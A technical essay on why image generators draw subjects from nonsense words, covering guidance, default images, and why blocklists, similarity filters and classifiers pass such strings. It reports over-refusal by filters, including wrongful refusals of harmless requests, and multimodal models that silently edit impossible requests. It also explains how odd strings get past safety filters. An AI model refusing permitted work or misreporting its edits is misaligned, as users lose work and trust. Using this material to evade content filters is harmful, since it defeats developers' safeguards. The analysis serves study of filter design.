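Spingarn and colleagues conclude that U-Nets rely on the encoder to work out how the words fit together, while transformers can do this themselves. But CLIP, which both of the older systems use, is another possible cause. If CLIP stores most of a prompt's meaning at the end marker, removing the context there would ruin the picture whatever the generator's design. To separate these causes, the researchers trained a small U-Net and a small transformer on pictures of coloured shapes, both with the same T5 encoder.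 The rates were 26% for the U-Net and 68% for the transformer. The design therefore seems to matter on its own, at least for tiny models, though CLIP may have worsened the large models' failure.

This makes the generator the more likely place for context to act in recent systems. A transformer can receive "growled", "stranger" and "owner" as isolated words and still relate them to one another. A dog could then appear without a nonsense word among them taking on any meaning from its neighbours. However, the experiment measured how well pictures matched what the prompts named. It did not test whether a generator can supply something the prompt leaves out, as the context claim requires.

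### A word with no meaning to choose from

Both studies also excluded prompts with misspellings or rare words, the ones most relevant here. *Follow the Flow* did so to keep the prompts simple, and Spingarn and colleagues did so because the generators often fail on such words even with full vectors. Their results therefore describe familiar words, and a nonsense word could plausibly behave the same way or differently.

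Context might affect a nonsense word more than a familiar one. Words with two meanings changed most with their surroundings, and a word with no settled meaning could be an extreme case. Language models are also good at extracting sense from garbled text. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) concludes that they do this by filtering out noise and inferring meaning from the context of what remains. An image generator that uses a large language model as its encoder, such as FLUX.2, might therefore receive a vector for the nonsense word that already reflects the rest of the sentence. But that study concerns how language models process text, and the vectors they pass to an image generator may not contain the same inference.

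Choosing between two known meanings is easier than inventing one. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) tested this choice in four models that handle text and pictures in one network. The researchers took a word's internal vector from a sentence and had the model draw from it. Of 20 words with two meanings, 15 produced pictures of the intended meaning in both sentences in three of the models, and 12.5 did in the fourth, averaged over two sentence orders.

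They also tried 30 pairs of descriptions in which the object had no name. The vectors showed the right objects for only two to eight pairs, depending on the model, and clearly beat chance in only two of the four models. So an encoder can sometimes put an unnamed dog into the vector of a nearby word, but not reliably. This is the best available evidence on what happens to a gap, and it suggests that if the gap is filled, most of the filling happens after the encoder.

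DALL-E 2, the system behind the original claim, fits neither study well because its generator works mainly from a single embedding for the whole picture. An odd word shares that embedding with the rest of the prompt, so a sentence full of cat clues could easily outweigh "glucose". That would make the context claim most plausible for DALL-E 2, the system it was first made about, and weaker for FLUX, where "glucose" keeps its own vector. It would also mean that shorter sentences around "glucose" should put more sugar in DALL-E 2's pictures, which anyone with access to the system could have checked.

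Combining the two studies' methods would settle most of this for an open generator with T5. A researcher would first encode "The thwif growled at the stranger who approached its owner" and draw from the vectors at "thwif" alone. If the picture showed a dog, the encoder must have mixed in the context. The researcher would then draw from the whole sentence, using context-free vectors for every word, including "thwif". A dog in this second picture would mean that the generator had filled the gap.

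The context-free vectors should take little computation to make, since Spingarn and colleagues saw no perceptible change in meaning when they averaged over more sentences. The sentences for "thwif" would need some care, because a language model writing ten of them may use the word for a small furry animal every time.

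## Why the generator always produces something

A plain diffusion generator cannot ask "What is a thwif?" or refuse to draw one. If "thwif" makes it draw a cat, the word is not a command in the ordinary sense, because a command is given to someone who can recognise it as a request and can question or refuse it. The drawing is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the same drawing from a human illustrator would be.

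### Conditioning and instruction

Without a prompt, a generator draws many subjects, some far more often than others. Conditioning on a prompt's embedding makes some of these subjects more likely and others less likely. Just as a weighted die still lands on some face at every throw, the generator still finishes a picture for every prompt.

The generator always produces a picture because its network must output an estimate of the noise at each step, and subtracting these estimates always ends in a picture, good or bad. Any list of numbers of the right length counts as an estimate. Training minimises the squared error, so when a caption carries no information, the best response is the estimate the network would have made without it. For example, suppose the noise in a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the caption doesn't help. An estimate of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, while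 an estimate of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, so training favours the estimate in between.

A language model also only shifts the odds of different outputs, yet people reasonably say that it follows or refuses instructions. Its outputs are text, so it can produce "I don't know what a thwif is", and its developers can train it to do so at the right moments. An image generator could at most draw a picture of that sentence, and garbled captions on the internet don't come with such pictures for it to learn from.

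The string "thwif" presumably appeared in none of the training captions, so the network's response to it carries over from strings with similar embeddings. Training never corrected that response, though "thwif" should arguably have no effect if training rewards the network for ignoring uninformative captions.

### How guidance magnifies a slight preference

A response that carries over in this way may be weak. Classifier-free guidance can make it strong. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed deleting the caption from a random share of the training examples, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a prompt. During generation, the system runs the network both ways at every step and combines the results:

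ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + s · (ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅))

In this formula, x is the unfinished picture, c is the prompt's embedding and ∅ stands for an empty prompt. The first term, ε(x, ∅), is the noise estimate without the prompt. The bracket is the change the prompt makes to that estimate, and the guidance strength s multiplies it. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, at s = 1 the result is the ordinary estimate with the prompt, and above 1 the prompt's change is exaggerated. Software for early versions of Stable Diffusion usually sets s to 7.5. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) · ε(x, c) − w · ε(x, ∅), so s = 7.5 corresponds to w = 6.5.

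Suppose the estimate for a single pixel is 0.3 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At a strength of 7.5, the guided estimate is 0.3 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.8, well above both.

Guidance multiplies the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. It uses the same factor whether that difference comes from a word that appeared in a million captions or from an accident of spelling, because the formula has no term for how well the network has learned the word. If the prompt doesn't change the prediction, the difference is zero and guidance has no effect at any strength.

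Researchers usually describe the effect in terms of probabilities. The noise estimate is proportional to the slope of the logarithm of a picture's probability, so adding multiples of estimates corresponds to multiplying powers of probabilities. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the resulting distribution as:

p̃(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) · (p(x | c) / p(x))^(s − 1)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", p(x) is the probability of the picture without the prompt, and p(x | c) is its probability with the prompt. The fraction measures how much more probable the prompt makes the picture.

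Suppose a generator draws cats and cars equally often without a prompt, and a prompt makes any cat picture twice as likely relative to any car picture. At a strength of 7.5, the odds of a cat become 2^7.5, or about 181 to 1.

| Odds of a cat over a car at strength 1 | Odds at strength 7.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 21 to 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 181 to 1 |

Guidance magnifies only the preference that the prompt adds. If the generator drew two cats for every car without a prompt, and the prompt didn't change that ratio, guidance would keep the odds at 2 to 1.

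By the same arithmetic, a nonsense word needs only a weak association with a subject to produce pictures of it often. Suppose a generator without a prompt draws a cat once in 10,000 pictures, and the word makes cats 3.4 times as likely relative to everything else. At a guidance strength of 1, about one picture in 3,000 would show a cat. At 7.5, about half would, because 3.4^7.5 is close to 10,000. An experimenter with an open generator could test how strong the association is by lowering the strength to 1 and counting again. If the word still produced cats, its association with them would be strong, but if it stopped, most of the earlier cats would have been due to guidance.

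### Why the 180-to-1 figure is only approximate

The 181-to-1 calculation applies to finished pictures, but the guidance formula works on noisy ones at every step. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that these calculations don't match, because raising probabilities to a power and then adding noise gives a different result from doing the two in the opposite order.

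An appendix to *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) shows that guidance takes the power of an average, while the usual reading of guidance requires the average of the powers. Suppose a noisy picture could turn into either of two finished pictures with equal chance, and the probability that the prompt belongs to the picture is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. The average is 0.5, and its 7.5th power is about 0.0055. Averaging the 7.5th powers instead gives about 0.23, or 41 times as much. Guidance therefore gives unfinished pictures that could still go either way less weight than the usual reading requires.

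Chidambaram and colleagues also give an example where, under the usual interpretation, raising the guidance strength should have no effect. They take two classes of pictures that never overlap, so every picture in the requested class fits the request with probability 1, and 1 to any power is still 1. But when they raised the strength, the samples crowded towards the edge of the class farthest from the other one. If the classes were cats and cars, the system would draw the cats least like cars and lose most of the variety among them. They also prove that strong enough guidance can push samples outside both classes when the network's estimates contain errors, which would explain distorted pictures at high settings.

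Changing the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise, does not make the usual interpretation of guidance correct either. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that two common samplers behave differently under guidance and that neither produces the distribution this interpretation predicts.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) solves a simplified version of guidance exactly. There, guidance exaggerates the features that the prompt favours and also pulls the results towards one particular picture, the one the model would produce from a starting canvas with no noise. The paper reports both effects in large image models, though the second only to a limited degree. That pull could make a nonsense word's pictures resemble one another more than the word alone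 would, so a high consistency score may partly reflect the guidance setting.

Guidance still strengthens preferences sharply, but nobody should expect to count 181 cats for every car.

### Default images

Some prompts give the generator very little information. Simonen and colleagues use the term "default images" for pictures that closely resemble one another even though their prompts are unrelated. They tested only Midjourney, so their findings may not apply to Stable Diffusion or DALL-E 2.

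Simonen and colleagues wanted prompts that a real user might type but that Midjourney probably could not interpret. They looked up each candidate in a search tool covering 5.8 billion pairs of pictures and captions, and preferred those that were missing or scarce. This is an indirect check, since Midjourney's own training data are not public. Their 130 prompts fall into six categories, one of which covers two languages:

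| Category | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 20 | "Shelan Creswell" |
| Altered words | 20 | "Greagoft" |
| Web addresses | 20 | the address of Facebook |
| Finnish words | 20 | "hevonen" (horse) |
| Tagalog words | 20 | "gubat" (forest) |
| Glitch tokens | 10 | "rawdownload" |
| Syllables and abbreviations | 20 | "bcd" |

Midjourney 6.1 drew four pictures for each prompt, 520 in all, with the same seed throughout and the settings for style and randomness at zero. Two of the researchers then sorted the pictures by eye and found ten kinds that kept recurring. One prompt could produce several kinds, and each kind could come from several prompts.

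The altered words are weaker evidence than they look. Simonen and colleagues illustrate the category with "tractoajrte", a garbled "tractor", but ten of the 20 words on their list begin with "Grea" and the other ten with "Shutta". A tokeniser might give each set of ten the same opening tokens, which would make similar pictures unsurprising. It is better evidence that the same pictures recur across different categories, because a Finnish noun and an invented name share no such beginning.

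Random strings of letters, the category closest to "wltlttf" and "nkblq", often produced default images too, but the researchers left them out of the main study because people who type them don't expect a coherent picture.

In further tests, adding a style such as cubism to "kinkku", Finnish for ham, changed the look of the default image but kept its motif. When unknown words were part of a longer prompt with familiar ones, Midjourney usually drew what the familiar words described instead of the default image. Combining two unknown prompts still produced default images, but combining all 20 prompts from one set rarely did.

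To see whether this happens in ordinary use, Simonen and colleagues collected 189,432 short prompts that Midjourney users had posted on the chat service Discord, along with the 757,728 pictures made from them. A program grouped similar pictures and discarded any group whose prompts shared words or meaning. That left 4,715 groups containing just under 5% of the pictures. The researchers warn that this share does not measure how common default images are on Midjourney. None of the ten pictures from the first experiment turned up. The researchers had expected this because users' pictures start from random seeds.

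Simonen and colleagues suggest that an unknown word leaves the generator in a flat region between the concepts it has learned, but they present this as a metaphor. Guidance could also contribute. If every unfamiliar string shifts the noise estimate slightly in the same direction compared with an empty prompt, a guidance strength of 7.5 would multiply that shift and steer all of them towards similar pictures. This is a guess, but anyone could test it on an open generator by lowering the strength.

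### Evoked pictures and fallback pictures

A generator can draw a picture of a definite subject from a nonsense word for either of two reasons. The word may have made that subject more likely than other strings would, or the picture may be a fallback that would have appeared for almost any string the generator could not interpret. Both kinds of picture can be crisp and attractive, and a person who sees only one picture cannot tell which kind it is.

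For an online survey, Simonen and colleagues took a prompt for a woman with "a black raven on top of her head", replaced "raven" with "Greagoft", and generated a picture. They showed 48 people the picture with the original wording and asked how satisfied they were with it. The average rating was 4.9 out of 7, slightly above the 4.6 for another picture that Midjourney had made from an unaltered prompt. A full default image for an unknown prompt averaged only 2.4.

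The picture may have rated highly because Midjourney treats "Greagoft" as "raven", or because the rest of the sentence supplied the missing meaning. Anything birdlike in it may also have come from one of Midjourney's fallback pictures, which shows a woman with a bird where her hat should be. The survey measured satisfaction and did not separate these causes.

Rerunning the experiment with a new seed, and then with a different nonsense word, would show whether the word evoked the picture or the generator fell back on a default. An evoked subject should remain when the seed changes and disappear when the word changes. Midjourney's default images did the opposite, changing considerably with the seed but little with the prompt.

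Computing Fraser's Purity@1 score comes close to making both changes at once, so high scorers such as "snudgeoid" and "wtxmtb" are unlikely to be fallbacks. A single picture of a cat for "thwif" may or may not be a fallback.

### When a language model reads the prompt first

Simonen and colleagues point out that a default image is currently the only sign that an image system could not interpret a prompt, whereas a language model can reply that it did not understand. Putting a language model in front of the generator makes that reply possible. The system can then also question or refuse a request, which makes "command" a better description of the prompt. How often it does so depends on how its developers built and trained it.

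Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, built a prototype at Google DeepMind that asks users for missing details. A language model lists the things likely to be in the picture and estimates how uncertain and how important each detail is. It asks about details that are both important and uncertain, such as the cuisine of a "homemade breakfast", adds the answers to the prompt, and sends it to an ordinary image generator. Within five rounds of questions, the pictures scored at least twice as high on a measure of how well they matched what the user wanted. People preferred them in more than 80% of 550 comparisons.

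A system that asks clarifying questions might respond to "a thwif on a sofa" by asking what a thwif looks like. Hahn and colleagues designed theirs for incomplete prompts but did not test it on meaningless ones. The generator at the end of such a system still draws whatever it receives.

The image model *Lens* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite prompts, with instructions that include "Do not ask questions." The language model has to return a single description of a scene, so it would probably turn a nonsense word like "thwif" into something that can be drawn.

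Commercial systems can refuse requests, but the refusals their developers describe are mostly for breaking rules. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (March 2025) describes image generation inside a chat model, which can decline a request in words. OpenAI measured the effect of these refusals on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards. Adding the refusals to the filters cut the share of results that broke the rules from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised wrongful refusals of acceptable requests from 5.9% to 14.4%.

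OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that reasons about a basic prompt before drawing the picture. The system also uses classifiers to refuse requests that break OpenAI's policies before they reach the image model. A meaningless string breaks no policy, so these checks give no reason to refuse it.

The best evidence on whether models that can interpret a request will decline an impossible one comes from picture editing. In *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that can both interpret and generate pictures. They wrote 1,050 pairs of similar requests, one possible and one impossible, such as drying out the third pond from the left in a picture with only one pond. No model refused more than 1.7% of the impossible requests. The best editor completed 68.4% of the possible ones and refused 0.4%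 of the impossible ones. Instead of refusing, the models usually described ponds that weren't there or edited the only pond without saying so.

Telling the models they could refuse helped, but they mostly refused indiscriminately. With that permission, the model that refused the most impossible requests (57.5%) also refused 35.6% of the possible ones. Shi and colleagues also tried a separate language model that used the picture and the request to write instructions for an image editor. The largest model they tried for this identified 38.6% of the impossible requests as impossible, but the editor drew them anyway.

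Training worked much better. Shi and colleagues trained the best editor on 38,224 pairs of possible and impossible requests, where the correct response to an impossible request was an explanation without a picture. The model then refused 93.0% of the impossible requests in the test and wrongly refused only 0.8% of the possible ones. Its editing also improved. So a system that draws pictures can learn to decline, provided that it is able to output a refusal and its training includes cases where refusing is correct.

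A nonsense word may be harder to catch than a missing pond. The model can inspect the picture and see that it has no pond, but nothing contradicts "a thwif on a sofa". The model would have to notice that it has no meaning for the word, and it could easily miss this if it can make a good guess from the spelling or the sentence.

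## Why the filter passes what the generator draws

A filter lets a prompt through unless it detects a reason to block it, and the generator makes a picture from any prompt it receives. A string that means little to either program can therefore pass the filter and still influence the picture. Whether a particular string gets through depends on how the filter makes its decision.

### How each kind of filter decides

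A blocklist compares strings, and nobody would think of adding "thwif" to one before seeing it produce a cat.

A similarity filter compares embeddings. Its developers store a concept anchor, which is the embedding of a forbidden concept such as "cat". The filter then computes the cosine similarity between each prompt and the anchor:

block if cos(e, a_k) > t_k for any concept k

Here e is the prompt's embedding, a_k is the anchor for concept k, and t_k is the threshold for that concept. Such a filter can catch "kitten" even if nobody listed the word, because the embedding of "kitten" is close to that of "cat".

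A trained classifier needs no anchors. Its developers collect prompts or pictures, label each as allowed or forbidden, and train a network to predict the label. The network outputs a probability, and the developers choose a threshold for it too. OpenAI's check for suggestive pictures in DALL-E 3 works this way.

An image filter can use either anchors or a trained classifier.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

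The image filter that accompanies Stable Diffusion is a similarity filter, and its code is public. The official description is thin. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* gives CLIP ViT-L/14 as the parent model and has "More information needed" where a description should be. The code that Hugging Face (2023) published is more informative. It has four steps:

1. The image half of CLIP turns the finished picture into an embedding.
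2. The program computes the cosine between this embedding and three anchors for "special care" concepts, then subtracts each concept's threshold.
3. If any of the three results is above zero, the program adds 0.01 to every score in the next step.
4. The program computes the cosine between the picture and 17 other anchors and subtracts a threshold for each. If any result is above zero, it flags the picture.

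One version of the routine then replaces a flagged picture with a black one.

Suppose one of the 17 anchors stood for "cat" and had a threshold of 0.240. A picture with a cosine of 0.235 to that anchor would score −0.005 and pass. If the picture had also exceeded the threshold for a special-care concept, perhaps "whiskers", the extra 0.01 would raise the score to 0.005 and the program would flag the picture. According to a comment in the code, a larger adjustment makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless images.

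The code does not name the 20 concepts. It only reserves space for their embeddings, which the program loads from a separate file. According to a paragraph that Hugging Face user natolambert proposed for Stable Diffusion's model card, in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer and set the threshold for each one by hand.

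The same paragraph says that the checker compares the "class probability" of harmful concepts, which is misleading because the code never computes a probability. Each of the 17 scores is a cosine similarity minus a fixed number. No score affects another, and the list contains no harmless concepts to compare them with.

### A fixed threshold and a ranking

A similarity filter therefore applies an absolute test, while the generator in effect makes a relative comparison. The argument that this lets nonsense words through has three premises and a conclusion:

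1. A similarity filter blocks a string only if its score with a forbidden concept is above a fixed threshold.
2. What the generator draws depends on which subjects fit the string better than others, and no minimum fit applies.
3. A string can fit cats better than it fits anything else and still fit them poorly.
4. Therefore a string can stay below the filter's threshold and still produce a cat.

CLIP's own arithmetic shows how this could work. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) gives 0.01 as the temperature that CLIP learned, which means that CLIP multiplies each cosine by 100 before turning it into a probability. Suppose "thwif" has a cosine of 0.26 with a picture of a cat, 0.20 with a picture of a car and 0.18 with a picture of a tree. The probability of the cat is:

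e^26 / (e^26 + e^20 + e^18) = 1 / (1 + e^−6 + e^−8) ≈ 0.997

Suppose a cat filter uses the embedding of the same cat picture as its anchor and blocks any prompt whose cosine with it is above 0.30. The cosine for "thwif" is 0.26, so the filter lets it through. Both calculations start from the same encoder and the same cosine but give different results.

The prompt "a cat" might score 0.32, 0.24 and 0.22 with the three pictures. CLIP would then give the cat picture a probability of 99.96%, barely more than it would with "thwif", but the filter would block "a cat".

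Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch "thwif", but it would also block harmless prompts. Suppose "a cat's-eye marble" scores 0.27 with the cat picture, because of the word "cat", and 0.33 with a picture of a marble. The prompt is harmless, since the marble is about 400 times as probable as the cat when the two pictures are compared. But it scores higher with the cat than "thwif" does, so any threshold low enough to block "thwif" would also block it.

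CLIP's training does not supply a threshold either. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *UniCLIP*, hoped that a model could learn one, a number b such that a cosine above b means a match and a cosine below b means no match. They subtracted b from every score:

exp((s_j − b)/τ) / Σ_k exp((s_k − b)/τ) = exp(s_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)

The factor exp(−b/τ) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The result is the same for every b, so training does not favor any value of b. In the example, subtracting 0.20 from all three scores leaves 0.06, 0 and −0.02, and the cat still gets 99.7%. The filter's developers therefore have to choose the threshold after training.

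### How far the analogy goes

This formula is CLIP's training objective, and a diffusion generator never computes it. But the probabilities of all the pictures the generator could draw also add up to one, so a string that fits cats poorly still leaves no probability for drawing nothing. Guidance then magnifies whatever preference the string adds.

The 99.7% figure does not carry over to a generator, partly because the example has only three candidates. If CLIP compared "thwif" with the cat picture and 10,000 others that each scored 0.20, the cat's probability would fall to about 4%, though it would still be the best match. A generator can draw a huge range of pictures, so to produce a cat, a string must match cats clearly better than other subjects, or guidance and the rest of the sentence must help.

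The third premise is the least certain. The default images that Simonen and colleagues found in Midjourney suggest that many unfamiliar strings don't fit any one subject better than others. Nobody seems to have published the cosines for "thwif", so the argument shows that such a string is possible but not that "thwif" is one. The argument also applies only to filters that use a fixed similarity threshold, and companies rarely publish enough to tell whether theirs do.

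Some encoders, such as SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, are trained in a way that is closer to the filter's test. SigLIP scores each pair of picture and text separately, so captions do not compete. *Language as a Label* (2025) compared the two approaches on pictures of everyday postures and found that SigLIP's scores were flatter and that adjusting the temperature did less to make its confidence match its accuracy than it did for CLIP. This was a small test on an unrelated task, but it suggests that changing the training objective alone would not produce a reliable threshold.

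### Why a ranking alone makes a poor filter

If the fixed threshold is the problem, the obvious fix is for the filter to rank subjects too. Bendou, Pasdeloup and colleagues (2024) tested both approaches with harmless classes in *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification*. They gave CLIP only the name of a class, such as "finch" or "bird", and used it to accept or reject one picture at a time.

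The absolute test used the single threshold that worked best over 1,000 practice tasks from one large picture collection, and applied it to six other collections. For the relative comparison, a language model listed ten things that people might visually confuse with the class. CLIP accepted a picture if it was closer to the class name than to the average embedding of those ten. A third rule set the threshold halfway between the other two. Each rule's score is the average of how well it accepted and how well it rejected, and 100 is perfect.

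| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 78.8 |
| Relative comparison | 66.2 |
| Halfway between the two | 79.6 |

The relative comparison did much worse on its own. Bendou and colleagues explain that it accepts any picture far from the ten confusable things, even one that has little to do with the class. A prompt filter that only ranked subjects would have the same problem with "nkblq". Some subject has to be nearest to the string, and if that subject is forbidden, the filter blocks a harmless string that would not have produced a picture of it.

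The halfway rule would classify both invented examples correctly. Suppose "thwif" has a cosine of 0.21 with the average of things that people confuse with cats. The threshold is then 0.255, halfway between 0.21 and the fixed threshold of 0.30, so the filter just catches "thwif" at 0.26. Suppose the confusable things for the marble include other marbles, and its cosine with their average is 0.32. The threshold rises to 0.31, and the marble passes at 0.27. In the actual test, however, this rule gained less than one point over the fixed threshold.

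The same tests showed that the best threshold differs from concept to concept. Pictures had lower cosines with the names of broad classes, such as "plants", than with those of narrow ones. A filter that used a threshold suited to "finch" for "bird" would miss many pictures of birds. Stable Diffusion's checker avoids this mistake by having a separate threshold for each concept.

### Other reasons a string can pass

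The filter may use a different encoder from the generator's, or a different part of the same encoder's output, such as CLIP's pooled vector instead of the vectors for separate tokens. Either way, a string can strongly affect the picture but hardly change the filter's score.

A filter with 20 anchors also tests for only 20 concepts, and a picture of anything else passes unless it resembles one of them. Rando, Paleka and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, found that Stable Diffusion's checker tests for sexual content but not violence. This gap affects ordinary prompts as much as nonsense ones.

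A trained classifier has a different weakness, because it learns from the prompts that people usually write. A very simple classifier might give each word a weight, add the weights to a starting score, and convert the total z into a probability that the prompt should be blocked, using 1/(1 + e^−z). If the starting score is −3, since most prompts are harmless, and "cat" has a weight of 6, a prompt with "cat" in it totals 3 and gets a probability of about 95%. "Thwif" appears in no training example and has no weight, so the total stays at −3, as it would for an empty prompt, and the probability is about 5%.

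Real classifiers work on subwords and would give "thwif" a score based on its pieces. But if the training examples contain no such strings, training won't correct that score when it is wrong.

### What a stricter filter costs

Companies could catch more strings by lowering their thresholds, but they would also block more harmless prompts, which vastly outnumber forbidden ones. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 prompts ask for something forbidden, and a filter catches 95 of these but also blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 999 harmless prompts, so more than nine out of ten of its refusals are mistakes. With a higher threshold, the filter might block only 0.1% of harmless prompts and catch 80 of the forbidden ones. Many companies would choose the higher threshold, and any nonsense word that scores between the two thresholds would get through.

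Users can easily run into over-blocking. In *This Prompt Contains Prohibited Words*, Zweig (2025) describes typing "Massacre of the Innocents" into NightCafe, an image service that ran Stable Diffusion 1.5. The phrase names a Bible story that medieval and early modern artists often painted, in which King Herod orders the killing of Bethlehem's male children. NightCafe replied that the prompt contained prohibited words.

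The wording of the refusal suggests a blocklist, which has no threshold to adjust but involves the same trade-off. Adding "massacre" to the list stops some prompts that should be blocked, but also stops prompts that name paintings with that word in the title. Removing it lets both through.

Zweig, a medievalist, had similar trouble with DALL-E 2, which refused a description of the Adoration of the Magi by Prudentius, a poet who wrote around the year 400. Zweig changed the suspect words one at a time. DALL-E 2 drew the scene only after "the virgin" had become "Mary", "breast" had become "lap" and "womb" was gone. This pattern fits a filter that blocks listed words, but it would also fit a classifier that adds up evidence from each word.

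The crucifixion produced the opposite result. DALL-E 2 drew it from the prompt "the crucifixion", but refused a three-sentence description of a man nailed to a cross with a wound in his side. Zweig suspects that the system takes descriptions too literally. A simpler explanation is that the words for the injuries triggered the filter and the title did not. If so, a prompt can name a violent subject in plain English and still pass if it avoids the words that trigger the filter. Nonsense words would then be an extreme case of a mismatch between filter and generator that ordinary vocabulary also produces. These were a few prompts on systems that have since changed, and they do not show how often either mistake occurs.

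### Whether an image filter is immune

An image filter takes no text, so for the most part a nonsense word cannot affect it. If "thwif" and "a cat" led to the same picture, Stable Diffusion's checker would give both the same score, because it scores only the picture. A prompt filter's failure to recognise the word would not matter. A decent cat detector after the generator would probably have caught the cat in the original demonstration.

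The filter still compares the picture's score with a fixed threshold. Even a photo and its correct label may have a cosine of only about 0.25, but a clear cat should exceed a well-chosen threshold. An odd string may produce a less clear picture, such as the blends that Matsuhira and colleagues got from vectors between two nouns. A picture that is half cat and half teapot could score below the threshold for "cat" and still look like a cat to most people.

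Nobody appears to have measured whether safety checkers give lower scores to pictures from nonsense words than to pictures of the same subject from ordinary prompts. They may not, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its checker use two halves of the same CLIP model, so the checker should often detect the features that the generator emphasises. This advantage would shrink for a generator that used a different text encoder.

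Newer systems check both the input and the finished image. In September 2026, OpenAI described a model in ChatGPT Images 2.5 that does this for all the text and pictures going into the image generator and for the image that comes out. OpenAI trained it to reason about what a prompt intends, which should help with "Massacre of the Innocents", whose intent is plain to anyone who knows the story. An isolated "thwif" gives such a model little to reason about, so for nonsense words the image check probably catches more than the input check.

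### One scale for everything forbidden

Most examples so far have had one forbidden concept, but a real filter has to cover many, and a developer may want to combine them into a single score for how unsafe a prompt is. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) tested whether embeddings have the structure such a score needs. The paper is about editing a prompt's embedding to remove unsafe content, but its measurements are also relevant to filters.

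Park, Lee and Shim had a language model list 30 terms for each of seven categories that safety researchers commonly use, including harassment, illegal activity and violence. They encoded the terms with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found, for each category, the few directions in the embedding space that best accounted for its terms. If unsafety were a single concept, the categories should share some of these directions.

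The researchers compared the categories with an overlap score, which is 1 if two categories have the same directions and about 0.01 if the directions are random. For reference, they did the same with groups of dog breeds and with unrelated harmless categories such as food and activities.

| Categories compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Groups of dog breeds | 0.076 |
| Unsafe categories | 0.028 |
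| Unrelated harmless categories | 0.021 |

The unsafe categories have little more in common with one another than unrelated harmless categories do. Directions from six of the categories covered the seventh much less well than they covered those six, and adding more directions did not close the gap. A filter's anchors for one kind of forbidden content are therefore unlikely to catch another kind.

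The choice of words also mattered. When Park and colleagues took two separate sets of five terms from the same unsafe category, the overlap between their directions was only 0.34. With ten terms in each set, it rose to 0.56. The overlaps for harmless categories were similar, at 0.37 and 0.62, so the instability is not specific to unsafe content. Two developers who choose different terms for the same concept can therefore end up with filters that disagree, particularly about unusual prompts.

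The experiment closest to an actual prompt filter used a linear classifier, which gives each term a score and divides the terms at a single cutoff. Park and colleagues trained it to separate unsafe terms from unrelated harmless ones, then tested it on terms it had not seen and on harmless terms that border on unsafe subjects, such as "boxing", "first aid" and "museum exhibit".

| Terms tested | Share on the unsafe side of the line |
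|---|---|
| Unsafe terms | 94.5% |
| Harmless terms near unsafe subjects | 27.0% |
| Unrelated harmless terms | 3.4% |

A single scale can separate most unsafe terms from most harmless ones, but it handles the terms in between poorly, including Zweig's painting title. A developer who moved the threshold to allow first aid and boxing would also let more unsafe terms through.

The 27% probably overstates the problem for a well-made filter. The training examples did not include harmless terms near unsafe subjects, and a classifier trained on some of these terms, labelled as harmless, should do better on the rest. The classifier was also linear, which is about the simplest kind. The paper's general pattern is better supported, because Park and colleagues found that removing unsafe directions had a similar effect with T5 and with a larger version of CLIP's encoder.

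All the terms were real words and short phrases, so the paper has no result for strings like "thwif". The classifier missed 5.5% of the unsafe terms, which means a filter can also miss forbidden requests written in ordinary English.

Park and colleagues replace the single scale with pairs of anchors, one unsafe and one a harmless counterpart, and compare the prompt's cosines with the two. This could detect a string that is slightly closer to the unsafe anchor even when both cosines are low. It could also misjudge nonsense strings, which must still fall on one side or the other of nearly every pair. With dozens of pairs, some of the differences would favour the unsafe anchor by chance, and whether they triggered an intervention would depend on how the method combined them.

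## Building prompt filters that read what the generator reads

A prompt filter can miss "thwif" because it processes the string differently from the generator. Developers can remove that difference by giving the filter the same vectors that the generator receives from its text encoder. The encoder produces these vectors before the first denoising step, so checking them takes almost no extra time. Since 2024, researchers have built several such filters and tested them mostly on published collections of prompts that people wrote, or generated with a program, to get forbidden pictures past a filter. Some of these prompts are largely nonsense.

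### The same encoder is not enough

The simplest filter of this kind is a similarity filter that uses the generator's encoder. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) tested one with the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Half of the test prompts were harmless, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. In one version of the test, an odd string replaced the forbidden word while keeping the prompt's embedding close to the original. The filter judged only 53% of the prompts in this version correctly, even though it used the same encoder as the generator.

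Liu and colleagues blame the other words in the prompt, which pull its embedding away from the forbidden concept. Their filter, Latent Guard, adds a small trained layer that picks out the relevant words:

1. A language model writes a prompt about each forbidden concept, then a twin of that prompt without the concept. If cats were forbidden, the pair might be "a cat asleep on a sofa" and "a child asleep on a sofa".
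2. CLIP's text encoder, which the developers leave unchanged, turns the concept and the prompt into vectors, one for each token.
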